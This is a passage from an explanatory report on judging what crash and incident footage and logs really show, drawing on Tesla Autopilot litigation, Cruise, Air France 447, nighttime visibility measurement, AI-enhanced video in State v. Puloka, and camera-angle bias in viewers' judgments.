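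The distances in the video matter less to Smith's argument than he suggested. At 62 mph the car covered about 91 feet per second, so a driver with a 1,000-foot view had 11 seconds to react. The 1,000-foot figure comes from McGee's testimony and the shape of the road. A driver who first noticed the Tahoe at 170 feet, where the software detected it, would have had only 1.9 seconds.

Schreiber's argument has a similar weakness if it rests on the video alone. Suppose that the Tesla could brake as hard as the Volvo in Tempe, and that a warned driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car would travel 136 feet before he braked and another 140 feet before it stopped, or 276 feet in all. With a warning at 170 feet, it would still have hit the Tahoe at about 54 mph. If the software had braked immediately at that distance, the car could have stopped with about 30 feet to spare. But the parties disputed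 whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking, and Moore acknowledged that he had never conclusively said emergency braking should have triggered.

In October 2024 Tesla also produced additional log data from the media unit, which may have been more useful to the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs said that the logs included two minutes of radar data and would prove that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. If they were right, and the car had warned McGee at that point, a driver with ordinary reactions could have stopped. The claim needs testing, because a radar return is not the same as recognizing a parked car. The list in the first step should include each sensor separately, since the radar may have detected the Tahoe at a different time from the software that produced the boxes in the video.

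The records also did not show why the car kept going. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous vehicles who testified for the plaintiffs, said she did not know why it would ignore such an obvious danger, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

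The data's absence may have hurt Tesla more than its contents did. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified exclusively about its handling of the data, which Bloom later ruled irrelevant to punitive damages. The motion quotes Cummings telling the press that she thought the jury had awarded those damages because of a "cover up". Koopman and Nelson, who commented days after the verdict, instead emphasized Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Nobody outside the jury knows how much each factor mattered. But if Smith was right that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla's defense, Tesla would have done better to find it in 2019.

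### Cruise: a video that officials did not see

Tesla failed to find its record. Cruise found its own quickly and tried to show it to officials, but many of them still didn't learn what had happened.

After the San Francisco collision on October 2, 2023, Cruise had a 45-second video that showed its car hitting a pedestrian, stopping, and then dragging the pedestrian. The next day, staff met with city, state and federal officials. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate those meetings. The firm's January 2024 report found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and in full in three of the meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging did not describe it, expecting officials to notice it in the video and ask questions.

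California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage Cruise presented had ended with the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video. The DMV received a copy on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later.

A note reading "video shown" is weak evidence that anyone in the room saw the dragging. In the terms used for drivers, it establishes presence, but not signal or recognition. Cruise could have avoided the problem by sending the file with a written description of what happened in it. A reviewer who receives a video should check its length against the original, watch it to the end and ask the holder in writing whether anything important happened before or after the clip.

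The car had a similar problem with its own data. In its technical review, the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, even though one of its cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view.

### Air France 447: what the recorder left out

Sometimes a record is missing because it was never made. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot flying, who sat on the right, pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The crew did not recover from the stall.

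Search teams retrieved the flight recorders from the ocean floor almost two years later. The data was intact, but the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, couldn't tell from it what the pilot flying had seen. Each pilot had a separate display. The BEA's 2012 final report says the recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left display and on a standby instrument, but not on the right display, which was the one in front of the pilot flying. The investigators found that the speed was wrong for 29 seconds on the left display and 54 seconds on the standby instrument. For the right display, they could only establish that it was wrong for at most 61 seconds.

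The recorder also didn't store the position of the flight director's crossbars, two lines on the display that guide the pilot in pitching and banking the plane. The BEA had to use other data to reconstruct what they might have shown. It concluded that the flight director's indications may have led the crew to believe that their actions were appropriate. This could help explain why a trained pilot kept pulling the nose up in a stall, but investigators cannot confirm from the recording that he was following the crossbars. The BEA recommended that regulators require recorders to store the crossbars' position and the flight data displayed to both pilots.

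A reviewer who treated the left display's airspeed as "the airspeed the crew saw" would have hidden this gap. It is safer to write down each missing item, along with the nearest substitute and the reason why the substitute might differ. An AI agent's log calls for the same list, although proving such a log complete takes further checks. For the human observers in the cases so far, the list might include these entries:

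| Not recorded | Nearest substitute | Why the substitute might differ |
|---|---|---|
| The airspeed in front of the pilot flying Air France 447 | The airspeed on the left display and the standby instrument | Each instrument could draw on a different probe |
| What officials saw of the Cruise video | The 45-second file | The connection could interrupt or blur the playback |
| When McGee looked up | His statements after the crash | He was in shock, and people judge short intervals poorly |
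| Which screen Vasquez was looking at | The direction of her gaze and Hulu's streaming times | She could have listened to the show while reading messages on another phone |

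## Testing whether a video shows what a person could have seen

Once a reviewer has the original video file, they can assess how far the picture differs from what a person at the scene could see. Light from the scene passes through a lens onto a sensor, software turns the sensor's readings into a compressed file, and a screen turns the file back into light. Any of these steps can hide something that was visible or reveal something that wasn't.

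Green proposes three tests for a picture that someone offers as evidence of what an observer saw:

- Image fidelity: the picture matches the scene in its geometry and in how light or dark each point is.
- Retinal fidelity: the picture casts the same image on the viewer's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, as the scene cast on the observer's.
- Psychological fidelity: the viewer looks at the picture with the same expectations, attention and stress as the observer had.

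Better equipment and careful viewing conditions could in theory achieve image and retinal fidelity, but Green argues that nothing can achieve psychological fidelity. He adds that a picture leaves out whatever happened outside the frame or before the recording began. For example, the clip of Vasquez looking down doesn't show the 72 circuits of the same route she had already sat through.

### From the street to the file

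Perspective, meaning the relative size and spacing of near and far things, depends only on the camera's position. That position also affects what appears behind the target. If a dashcam sits two feet to the side of the driver's eyes, a pedestrian 200 feet away shifts by two feet against a background another 200 feet behind. That can be enough to move a dark coat from a bright patch of road to a dark hedge.

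The lens determines how much of the scene fits in the frame. Human vision covers about 200 degrees, more than most cameras, and a wider lens makes everything in the frame smaller. But how large things look depends as much on the size of the print or screen, and on how far away the viewer sits, as on the lens. Green says it is meaningless to claim that a 50 mm lens captures what the eye sees, as photographers sometimes do in testimony, or that it represents the human eye, as Police1, a website for police officers, does. He photographed the same scene at 35 mm and at 105 mm, and when he enlarged the 35 mm picture to three times its size and cropped it, it looked virtually the same as the 105 mm picture.

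Exposure is the amount of light the sensor collects for each picture. Automatic meters assume that a scene reflects about 18 percent of the light falling on it, which is roughly right by day but badly wrong on a dark road. A still camera can keep its shutter open for seconds, while the eye adds up light over a few tenths of a second at most, so a photographer can make a dark road look almost as bright as they like. Video can instead make the road look too dark, because at 30 frames per second each frame can collect light for at most a thirtieth of a second. The camera can amplify a weak signal, but this also amplifies the noise.

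Kayfetz (2015), in *Is the camera the same as the human eye?*, estimates that a street lamp at night is probably tens of thousands of times brighter than the shadows under parked cars, and that a courtroom video has a dynamic range of only a few thousand to one. Anything too dark for the camera's range is recorded as the same black. If that happened to Herzberg's coat and the road behind it, brightening the Tempe video can't recover her outline, because the file holds the same value for both.

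Compression can erase faint differences that the sensor captured. To save space, the software discards detail that viewers are unlikely to notice and often stores only what changed since the last frame. A slightly darker shape in a dark area is easily lost. Brief events can also fall between frames, especially with security cameras that record only a few frames per second, so a video without a muzzle flash is weak evidence that nobody fired.

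### From the screen to the eye

A faithful file can still give the viewer the wrong picture. Vision scientists measure size as the angle an object covers at the eye, which for small objects is roughly its height divided by its distance. Green's example is a six-foot pedestrian 150 feet away:

6 ÷ 150 = 0.04 radians, or 2.29 degrees

If the pedestrian is one inch tall in a photograph, a viewer has to hold the photograph 25 inches away to see the pedestrian at the same visual angle as at the scene. If the pedestrian is a quarter of an inch tall on a phone, the right distance is about six inches, and at arm's length the pedestrian looks far too small.

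Kayfetz, who prepares visibility videos for lawyers and has testified more than 500 times, takes care over how large objects look to the jury. He records at least a 90-degree view and projects it on an eight-foot-wide screen, eight feet from the jury. But a 90-degree picture that fills that screen looks life-size only from four feet away. From eight feet, a pedestrian in the middle of the screen looks about half as large as in life. Kayfetz says precise viewing distance is critical only when size, contrast or the angle from the line of sight limits what people can see, but that includes the case of a dark figure far down a road.

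The lighting in the viewing room also affects what a reviewer can see. Eyes adapt to the surrounding light, so a person watching night footage in a bright office loses contrast in the dark parts of the picture. Drivers also have trouble seeing into the dark, because their eyes adjust to their headlight beams or to oncoming glare. The viewer may therefore see less or more than the driver did. A reviewer can at least dim the room, wait for everyone's eyes to adjust, and note the screen's settings so that someone else can repeat the viewing.

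### Body cameras and the opposite claim

The Tempe video hid a pedestrian, but police trainers often make the opposite complaint about body cameras, that they record things an officer could not have seen. In the Force Science Institute's *10 limitations of body cams you need to know for your protection*, director Bill Lewinski says that footage of a dimly lit scene may show more detail than the officer could make out at the time. For example, the video might show that a suspect was holding a cell phone when the officer could judge only by the suspect's posture and movement.

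The institute sells training to police and advertises its certification course in the same document. The claim also helps officers whose use of force looks unjustified on video. The claim could still be true, because a sensitive sensor can amplify weak light, but Lewinski gives no measurements.

Camera specifications also don't establish whether a person could have seen what a video shows. Police Magazine reports that one body camera, the Axon Flex, can record at 0.1 lux. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and 0.1 lux is about a third of the light from a full moon. But a camera that can record something in such dim light doesn't necessarily show a phone more clearly than an eye would. Police Magazine's *Testing Body Cameras for Image Fidelity* also cites a Royal Canadian Mounted Police study that found major discrepancies between manufacturers' advertising and how their systems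 performed.

Two other trainers, Craig Geis and David Blake, argue more broadly in Police Chief Magazine's *Efficacy of Police Body Cameras for Evidentiary Purposes* (2015) that a body camera will record more of an event than a human can see. They write that the cameras cover 95 to 170 degrees, while a person can take in useful information from only 55 to 60. This comparison understates what a person can see, because the 55 to 60 degrees is what someone takes in at a brief glance without moving their eyes or head. An officer can look to the side while a chest-mounted camera keeps pointing forward.

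A later experiment found that officers notice some events that their body cameras miss. Murray, Lewinski and colleagues (2024), in *The eyes have it*, ran 44 active-duty officers through a use-of-force scenario with six critical events and compared eye-tracking data with body-camera footage. The officers attended to 80.5 percent of the events, and the cameras captured 66.2 percent. Lewinski had an interest in this result too, since it suggests that officers respond to threats missing from the video. But it is evidence against the idea that body cameras generally show more than the officer saw.

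The experiment examined where the cameras pointed, so it did not test the low-light claim. A reviewer can test that claim for a particular case by taking the same model of camera to a place with the same light and having someone hold up either a phone or a training pistol. One group of people stands where the officer stood and names the object, and another group names it from the footage.

### Measuring the light

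A reviewer can also test visibility without pictures, by measuring whether there was enough contrast to see the target. Green's *Determining Visibility* sets out a procedure that relies on the distinction between illuminance, the light that falls on a surface, and luminance, the light that the surface sends toward the eye. Black clothing reflects about 2 to 5 percent of the light and white clothing about 60 to 80 percent. Under the same street lamp, a white coat therefore has at least 12 times the luminance of a black one.

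The first step is to recreate the scene, with the same or very similar clothing in the same position relative to the street lamps. Moonlight seldom matters, but clouds, rain and the glow of a nearby city do, and so do shop lights that are on at 9 p.m. and off at 2 a.m. If there was some daylight, the reviewer needs to match the sun's position, which is easiest on the anniversary of the accident. At twilight, the timing needs to be close because the light changes quickly. Marr, Neale and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Digital Imagery in Limited Time Conditions of Dawn, Dusk and Twilight*, measured 374 lux at sunset on a Colorado road and 1.41 lux 32 minutes later, which means the light halved every four minutes on average.

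Next, the reviewer puts a luminance meter where the observer's eyes were and measures the target and the background right beside it. If the observer was looking through a windshield, the reviewer should take the readings through it too. For a car accident, the reviewer should repeat the readings at several distances, because headlights change the contrast as the car gets closer. They brighten a nearby pedestrian more than the road far behind, so a pedestrian who was darker than the background can briefly match it and become almost invisible.

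Contrast is then a simple fraction:

Contrast = (target luminance − background luminance) ÷ background luminance

A negative result means the target is darker than its background. Glare from oncoming headlights spreads a veil of light over the whole scene, and the reviewer adds its luminance to the denominator. If the target has light and dark parts, Green advises calculating each edge separately and using the one with the highest contrast. For Herzberg, that means calculating the contrast of her white shoes and her dark coat separately. Averaging the two could produce a contrast near zero for a person who was easy to see.

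The hardest step is finding the threshold, the smallest luminance difference that an observer can just detect. Most analysts start from a model by the lighting researcher Werner Adrian. The Federal Highway Administration's *Enhanced Night Visibility Series* (2005) gives its basic equation, which in simplified notation is:

Threshold difference = k × (A ÷ α + B)²

Here α is the target's angular size in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), and A and B depend only on how bright the background is. The factor k sets how reliable detection must be. It is 1 if observers detect the target half the time and 2.6 if they detect it 99.9 percent of the time. The full model multiplies the result by further factors for short glances, older observers and whether the target is lighter or darker than its background. *The Adrian/CIE Visibility Model* (Kline, Kline and Kline, 2021) provides a free online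 calculator for a modified version of the model.

The last step compares the actual difference with the threshold. The International Commission on Illumination, the standards body known as the CIE, defines the result in its vocabulary entry *visibility level* (2020):

Visibility level = actual luminance difference ÷ threshold difference

Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a luminance of 0.20 candelas per square meter, the road behind it has a luminance of 0.50, and the threshold difference, which observers detect 50 percent of the time, is 0.01. These numbers are invented but plausible for a lit street.

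| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance difference | 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.30 candelas per square meter |
| Contrast | (0.20 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Visibility level, 50 percent threshold | 0.30 ÷ 0.01 | 30 |
| Visibility level, 99.9 percent threshold | 0.30 ÷ 0.026 | 11.5 |

At the same contrast, the coat has two different visibility levels, depending on the choice of k. A reviewer who reads "visibility level 30" in an expert's report should therefore ask which threshold the expert used.

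### What drivers need in practice

A driver might not notice a target with a visibility level above 1, because Adrian's model is based on laboratory subjects who knew what to look for and where and when it would appear. For real driving, Green multiplies the near-certain threshold by another ten, which makes it 26 times the 50 percent threshold. The coat in the example only just meets this higher threshold.

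In *Threshold Visibility Levels for the Adrian Visibility Model under Nighttime Driving Conditions*, Ising, Fricker and colleagues (2003) used earlier road experiments to calculate the visibility level at which drivers detected a target. Median thresholds ranged from 1 to 23 for alerted drivers, who knew that a target would appear, and from 13 to 210 for unalerted drivers. The ranges are wide because the driver's age, the headlight beam and the target's reflectivity all strongly affect the threshold.

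At a visibility level of 30, the coat is above every median for alerted drivers but near the bottom of the range for unalerted ones. A reviewer could fairly say that someone looking for the pedestrian would probably have seen the coat, but not that an ordinary driver would have. At 11.5, the coat falls in the middle of the alerted range and just below the unalerted one, so even the first statement becomes doubtful. The unalerted figures are weaker evidence than the alerted ones because Ising and colleagues applied a correction for expectation instead of testing surprised drivers.

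Street lighting doesn't guarantee visibility levels like these. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the American guideline for street lighting design uses levels of 2.6 to 3.8 in practice. A street can meet the guideline and still leave an unexpected object below the visibility level many drivers need.

Whether people recognize what they see also depends only partly on contrast. *Comparing A Timed Exposure Methodology* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers hung reflective balls in the path of drivers. All the drivers who knew about the ball identified it, at an average distance of 632 feet. Of those who didn't know, more than 70 percent failed to respond, and the rest recognized it at less than 50 feet. Two-thirds of those who failed to respond said they had seen the ball. They had detected a light, but it didn't look like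 anything they needed to avoid.

Muttart and colleagues ran their own tests with 48 people in parked cars. They covered the windshield with a film that turned clear for about 0.3 seconds, roughly one glance, and asked the participants what was on the road. Visibility level accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in how often people recognized a target. A reflective license plate had a very high visibility level, but only a fifth of the participants could tell what it was. The researchers chose some targets to expose the model's weaknesses, so it may do better with ordinary ones. The model also doesn't account for where the driver is looking, even though thresholds rise steeply toward the edge of vision.

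### The 1,700-foot estimate

In the report passages that Phoenix New Times quotes, Wolf Technical Services bases its 1,700-foot estimate for Tempe on the bright street lighting and the eyesight that Arizona requires for a driver's license.

Neither ground shows how much the woman contrasted with her background. According to Green's website, Visual Expert, people see surfaces by the contrast at their edges, and illuminance measures only the light that falls on them. The eyesight argument relies on Arizona's requirement of 20/40 vision, which means being able to make out details about two minutes of arc across. A person one foot wide covers two minutes of arc at 1,719 feet, so Wolf may have got its figure from this calculation. If so, the firm judged the visibility of a woman in a dark coat at night by a standard that opticians test with black letters on a bright white chart.

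Nobody has published luminance readings for Herzberg's clothes and the road behind her, so her visibility level can't be calculated. But the thresholds still indicate how much closer an unalerted driver would have to be to see her. Comparing the ends of the two ranges from Ising and colleagues shows that unalerted drivers needed roughly ten times the visibility level that alerted drivers did. In Adrian's equation, the threshold for a very small target falls with the square of the distance as the car approaches. Under street lighting alone, a tenfold gain in visibility level therefore requires dividing the distance by at least the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The actual factor would be larger, because the threshold falls more slowly once the target is no longer very small.

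Comparisons with real driving suggest a similar correction. Muttart and colleagues studied drivers who had cameras in their own cars and came upon deer at night. On average, the drivers were braking or swerving hard about 82 feet from the deer. Experiments on closed courses gave distances 1.7 to 4.9 times as long. The largest overestimate came from a study in which people drove slowly toward a moose decoy they knew was there and stopped when they first saw it, a method much like the one the officer in Tempe used to get the 637-foot sighting distance.

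| Starting distance | Correction for an unalerted driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf's estimate, 1,700 feet | Ten times the visibility level | At most 540 feet |
| Police sighting, 637 feet | Ten times the visibility level | At most 200 feet |
| Police sighting, 637 feet | Divide by 4.9, as in the moose study | 130 feet |

A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needed 167 feet to stop. Wolf's figure is well above that even after the correction, but only if it was right for an alerted driver. The police sighting is the better starting point because it came from someone looking down the actual road. After the correction, the police distance is either barely enough to stop in or too short.

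The 130-foot figure is probably too low. The 82-foot figure for deer includes the time drivers took to start braking, and the database leaves out anyone who noticed a deer early and slowed down gently. Deer also tend to run into the road, while Herzberg had been walking across it for several seconds. The 200-foot figure could also be too low, because headlights may have added contrast at close range and the curve in the road may have shortened the officer's view.

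Still, an ordinary motorist would have had a much smaller margin than "1,700 feet" suggests. The argument against Vasquez is stronger than it would be against a random motorist, because her job was to watch for hazards that the car might miss, so she should have been closer to an alerted observer.

### Video calibrated at the scene

Juries and review boards find visibility levels hard to picture, so experts often make a new video at the scene and calibrate it, adjusting the image until it shows about as much as a person there could see. The new video gives viewers a better guide to visibility than the original footage, though it doesn't correct that footage. There are three main ways to calibrate it.

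On-site matching relies on people's visual judgment. Kayfetz's team sits at the driver's position with a computer screen and adjusts the image until the experts present agree that it shows the same level of detail as the road in front of them. They save that image and adjust the rest of the video to match it. But the experts work for one side in a lawsuit and know where the pedestrian will be, so even honest experts could settle on an image that is a little too bright or too dark.

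Contrast charts make the judgment easier to check. *Nighttime Photography* (Holohan, Billing and Murray, 1989) describes an early version in which an observer looked at signs in varying shades of gray and later picked the photographic print that matched. Marr and colleagues placed two charts 75 feet from the camera, one of which had 24 circles that varied in contrast and fineness of pattern. If the observer on the road could make out 15 circles, viewers should be able to make out the same 15 on the screen. *Enhancing Contrast-Sensitivity Charts for Validating Visual Representations of Low-Illumination Scenes* (Sprague, Meza-Arroyo and colleagues, 2019) describes charts with randomized contrast levels and a wedge in each target that can point in different directions. Observers who claim to see a target have to say which way its wedge points, which tests the claim.

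The third approach uses measurement instead of judgment. In *A Quantitative Method for Accurately Depicting Still Photographs or Video*, Suway and Welcher (2016) measure the contrast in the scene and adjust the image until it has the appropriate contrast, to remove bias in interpretation. Kayfetz rejects the need for this and writes that there is "no usable connection" between meter readings and an image in court. His objection has some force for lamps and other bright objects, because no projector can reproduce their brightness. It is less convincing for a coat against a road, because the screen may be able to reproduce both luminances and a technician can then check whether the contrast is right.

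Measuring a whole road with a spot meter is slow because someone has to aim it at one object after another. Special luminance cameras are faster but can need up to 30 seconds for a single picture in low light. An ordinary digital camera can also measure luminance if its sensor responds in proportion to the light. *Digital Camera Calibration for Luminance Estimation in Nighttime Visibility Studies* (Allin, Ising and King, 2007) explains that the response is proportional only over a middle range of brightness, and that the user also has to correct for noise, temperature and color. *A Method for Digital Video Camera Calibration for Luminance Estimation* (Suway and Suway, 2017) extended the technique to video, so an investigator can mount a camera near the driver's eyes, drive through the scene and turn frames into luminance maps. Suway and Suway checked the results against a standard meter,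 and they later improved the accuracy in low light in *A More Robust Method for Digital Video Camera Calibration for Luminance Estimation* (2022).

A luminance map is useful even if no jury sees it, because it supplies the numbers for the visibility-level calculation. An incident video can seldom be used as a luminance map, because the camera usually adjusted its exposure automatically and nobody calibrated it beforehand.

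### What the validation studies tested

Researchers have checked calibrated images against people's judgments, with mostly encouraging results. Krauss, Kuzel and colleagues (2006), in *Validation of Digital Image Representations of Low-Illumination Scenes*, found that experimenters and test subjects chose closely matching brightness settings for prints, monitors and projectors. This agreement is good evidence that the method doesn't depend much on who adjusts the image, but weaker evidence that the image is right, since people can agree on a wrong setting.

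In *Validation of High Dynamic Range Photography*, Todd, Sala and colleagues (2012) asked people who didn't know the purpose of the study to rate how visible various objects were, both on site and in photographs. High dynamic range photography, which combines several exposures into one picture, represented most of the objects more faithfully than a standard photograph did. Because this wasn't true of every object, an expert who uses the technique should still check the particular object that matters in the case.

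The closest test of courtroom video is Ayres and Kayfetz's *Calibration and Validation of Videographic Visibility Presentations* (2010). They took people to a road at night, asked what they could see, and later showed them a calibrated video of the same scene. In their conference abstract, they report that the comparison "demonstrated the utility of the techniques" but don't give the rate of agreement. Kayfetz makes his living from such videos, so an independent repetition with published error rates would be stronger evidence.

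In all three studies, people looked at a scene because someone had asked them to. The results bear on image fidelity and, to some extent, retinal fidelity. None of the researchers tested whether a viewer at a screen notices what a driver with no warning would notice.

### Green's objection and the calibrators' reply

Green's main objection is that calibration can't remove the differences between a driver on the road and a juror watching a video. A driver searches the road out of habit, with no idea what is coming, while steering and watching other traffic. The juror isn't driving, knows there is a pedestrian, and can look straight at the right spot. Once the juror finds her, they conclude that the driver should have found her too. Green thinks high dynamic range pictures could make matters worse, because they look so real that viewers trust them more. He also rejects the defense that a video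 shows only "what was there to be seen", because it doesn't specify who could have seen it.

Kayfetz accepts that jurors know too much. His reply is that a visibility video isn't supposed to reproduce what the driver saw. It shows what a person with normal vision could see under stated conditions, and an expert then explains the difference that expectation makes. California courts, he notes, admit such material to illustrate an expert's opinion, not as proof of what it depicts. He also tries to limit the jurors' advantage:

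- Jurors see each sequence once, at full speed, without freeze frames or arrows.
- The video starts well before the accident site, so that they don't know at once where to look.
- Some runs contain no collision.
- A timer in the corner shows how long the driver had left to brake or steer.

These precautions help, and a reviewer should insist on them, but they don't make jurors unalerted observers, because people who have heard days of testimony about a pedestrian will look for one. The reflective-ball experiment shows how much knowing what to look for can matter.

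Kayfetz's reply works better when a video is used to show that a driver couldn't have seen a pedestrian in time than when it is used to show that the driver would have. If alerted viewers can't find the pedestrian in a well-calibrated, life-size video until it is too late to stop, an unalerted driver almost certainly couldn't have done better. If they find her easily, that shows only that the contrast was sufficient. It doesn't establish whether a driver would have noticed her, and Green is right that looking at the video again won't either.

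A reviewer can better estimate what a person could have seen by using viewers who know nothing about the case. These viewers can be limited to a single glance, as in the shutter tests by Muttart and colleagues. Recognition rates at different distances in those tests closely tracked how real drivers had responded to deer and small animals, but a close fit is easy to get with only a few distances to compare. Any such test should include trials with no target. In 13 of 80 empty trials outdoors, participants reported something on the road that wasn't there, so a reviewer who counts only correct detections would mistake some lucky guesses for good eyesight.

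## How enhancement, camera angle and replay change what viewers conclude

People who calibrate a video try to match what a person at the scene could see. But most footage that reaches a jury or review board was prepared by people who wanted to make the event easier to follow. They may have sharpened the picture, chosen the camera with the clearest view, slowed the video down or turned it into an animation. Any of these can change what viewers conclude about the people on screen.

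### Pixels the camera never recorded

In 2021 a bystander filmed about ten seconds of a shooting on an iPhone, and prosecutors in King County, Washington, charged Joshua Puloka with three murders. The video was blurry and low-resolution, so Puloka's lawyers hired a videographer to improve it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that enlarges and sharpens footage, and with ordinary editing software. The judge in *State v. Puloka* had to decide whether the jury could see the enhanced video.

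Any program that enlarges a picture has to fill in pixels that the camera didn't record. Interpolation does this with a fixed formula. Suppose two neighboring pixels have brightness values of 40 and 80, and an analyst wants three more between them. Linear interpolation fills in 50, 60 and 70. Nearest-neighbor interpolation copies whichever recorded value is closer, and bicubic interpolation fits a smooth curve through a larger patch of pixels. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same file gets the same enlarged picture, which has no more detail than the original.

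A learned upscaler fills in pixels using patterns from other images. Developers commonly train one by degrading sharp pictures and having the model restore the originals. Given a dark smudge at the end of someone's arm, the model produces a sharp shape like those that matched similar smudges in training. It might produce a gun because the person was holding one, or because people in similar poses in the training images often were.

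The frame may not contain the information needed to tell these apart. Enlarging a picture four times in each direction replaces every pixel with 16, and countless arrangements of 16 pixels average to the original value. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defense lawyers, Resch cites a mathematical result from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference showing that the more realistic a restored image looks, the less certain it must be as a guide to the real scene, and that perfect realism at least doubles the unavoidable uncertainty.

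Making an enhanced image look realistic can make it less accurate. Suppose a pixel was equally likely to have been black (0) or white (100). A program that fills in gray (50) is always off by 50, so its average squared error is 2,500, and the picture looks blurred. A program that has to produce realistic pixels must pick black or white. It is right half the time and off by 100 the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000.

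Software can legitimately recover some detail from video by combining frames. A handheld phone moves slightly between frames, so each frame samples slightly different points of the scene. An expert who relies on this method should be able to show which frames a detail came from.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, Puloka's expert argued that the source video had motion blur and fuzzy, "blocky" edges, and that Topaz added sharpness, definition and smoother outlines. But he didn't know what videos the developers had trained the model on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

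The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the software had added and removed information and altered shapes and colors. The pixel count is the weakest of these objections, because bicubic interpolation at the same magnification would also calculate about 15 of every 16 pixels. The stronger objection is that no independent examiner could trace where the new values came from.

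On March 29, 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced video under *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that requires a novel scientific technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The judge held that this community was forensic video analysts, although video producers use such tools widely. The analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The judge also wrote that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that admitting the video could lead to a "trial within a trial" about the model. The jury saw the original footage and convicted Puloka in May 2024. He was sentenced to life without parole.

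As of December 2025, according to Resch, no published US decision had approved video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence, and no appeals court had reversed the Puloka ruling. That record is thin, and Puloka is a trial court ruling that doesn't bind other courts. It also depended heavily on what the defense had failed to produce, including any validation tests, so a party that brought test results might do better. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, expects courts to keep excluding such evidence unless they learn more about what goes into the models.

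Courts usually accept a duplicate of a recording as readily as the original, so Resch urges defense lawyers to argue that an AI-enhanced video is not a duplicate because it doesn't accurately reproduce the original. If the judge agrees, the side offering the video has to defend the software's reliability. In *Puloka*, the defense wanted the enhanced version, but the same argument applies when prosecutors offer one.

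A reviewer outside a courtroom can test the software. They can film a known object clearly, degrade the recording until it is as poor as the incident footage, and run it through the same program with the same settings. Repeating this with phones, guns and empty hands shows how often the program makes one look like another. The reviewer should run each clip more than once, since some tools give a different result every time.

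Generative processing can leave visible traces. Resch lists waxy skin, lettering that changes shape from frame to frame, and eyeglasses that blend into a face. Footage without such traces may still have been processed, so the reviewer needs the original file and the software's version and settings either way. A reviewer can use an enhanced copy to decide where to look in the original, but it is poor evidence of what anyone at the scene could see, because its sharpest details may have come from the training images.

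### Whose camera the viewer looks through

Untouched footage can also lead viewers to different conclusions, depending on where the camera was. Turner, Caruso, Dilich and Roese tested this in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (2019). In eight experiments with 2,119 participants, they compared judgments of the same incident filmed by a camera on the body of the person being judged and by a dashboard camera. People who saw the body-camera version judged the act less intentional, both in staged scenes and in real police videos.

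Researchers traced part of the difference in how viewers judge dashcam and body camera footage to how prominent the officer is in the picture. A dashcam can show the officer's whole body, while a body camera shows whatever is in front of the officer, with perhaps a pair of hands at the edge of the frame. Viewers seem to attribute more intent to a person they can see.

In experiments that began in the 1980s, the psychologist G. Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues found that people judged a recorded confession more voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect than when it showed the suspect and the interrogator equally.

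In these experiments, body-camera footage biased viewers in the officer's favor when they judged intent, despite the police trainers' complaints about the cameras. The experiments can't establish which camera leads viewers to the right answer, since nobody has an independent measure of what an officer in a real video intended. But a review board that watches only one of the two recordings should expect its view of the officer's intent to depend partly on which one it got.

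### The shooting of Renee Good

On January 7, 2026, Jonathan Ross, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her SUV on a residential street in Minneapolis. The SUV had been partly blocking the street when two other agents walked up. One pulled at her door handle and put his hand through the open window. The SUV backed up, then moved forward and turned right. Ross, who had walked around to the front, fired three shots.

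Officials soon gave incompatible accounts of the footage, several of which appear in FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video*. President Donald Trump posted a video taken from a distance and wrote that Good "ran over the ICE Officer". Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said the agent "fired defensive shots" because he feared for his life. Minneapolis's mayor, Jacob Frey, said the video showed "an agent recklessly using power".

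News organizations compared the videos frame by frame. The Washington Post's analysis, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The ICE agent in Minneapolis was not in the vehicle's path*, came out before the public had seen the video from Ross's own phone. Reuters' *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis* covers that video as well. Each angle settles some points and leaves others open:

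| Camera | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander, from a distance | The SUV moves forward and seems to hit Ross | Whether there was a gap between them, since the picture is grainy |
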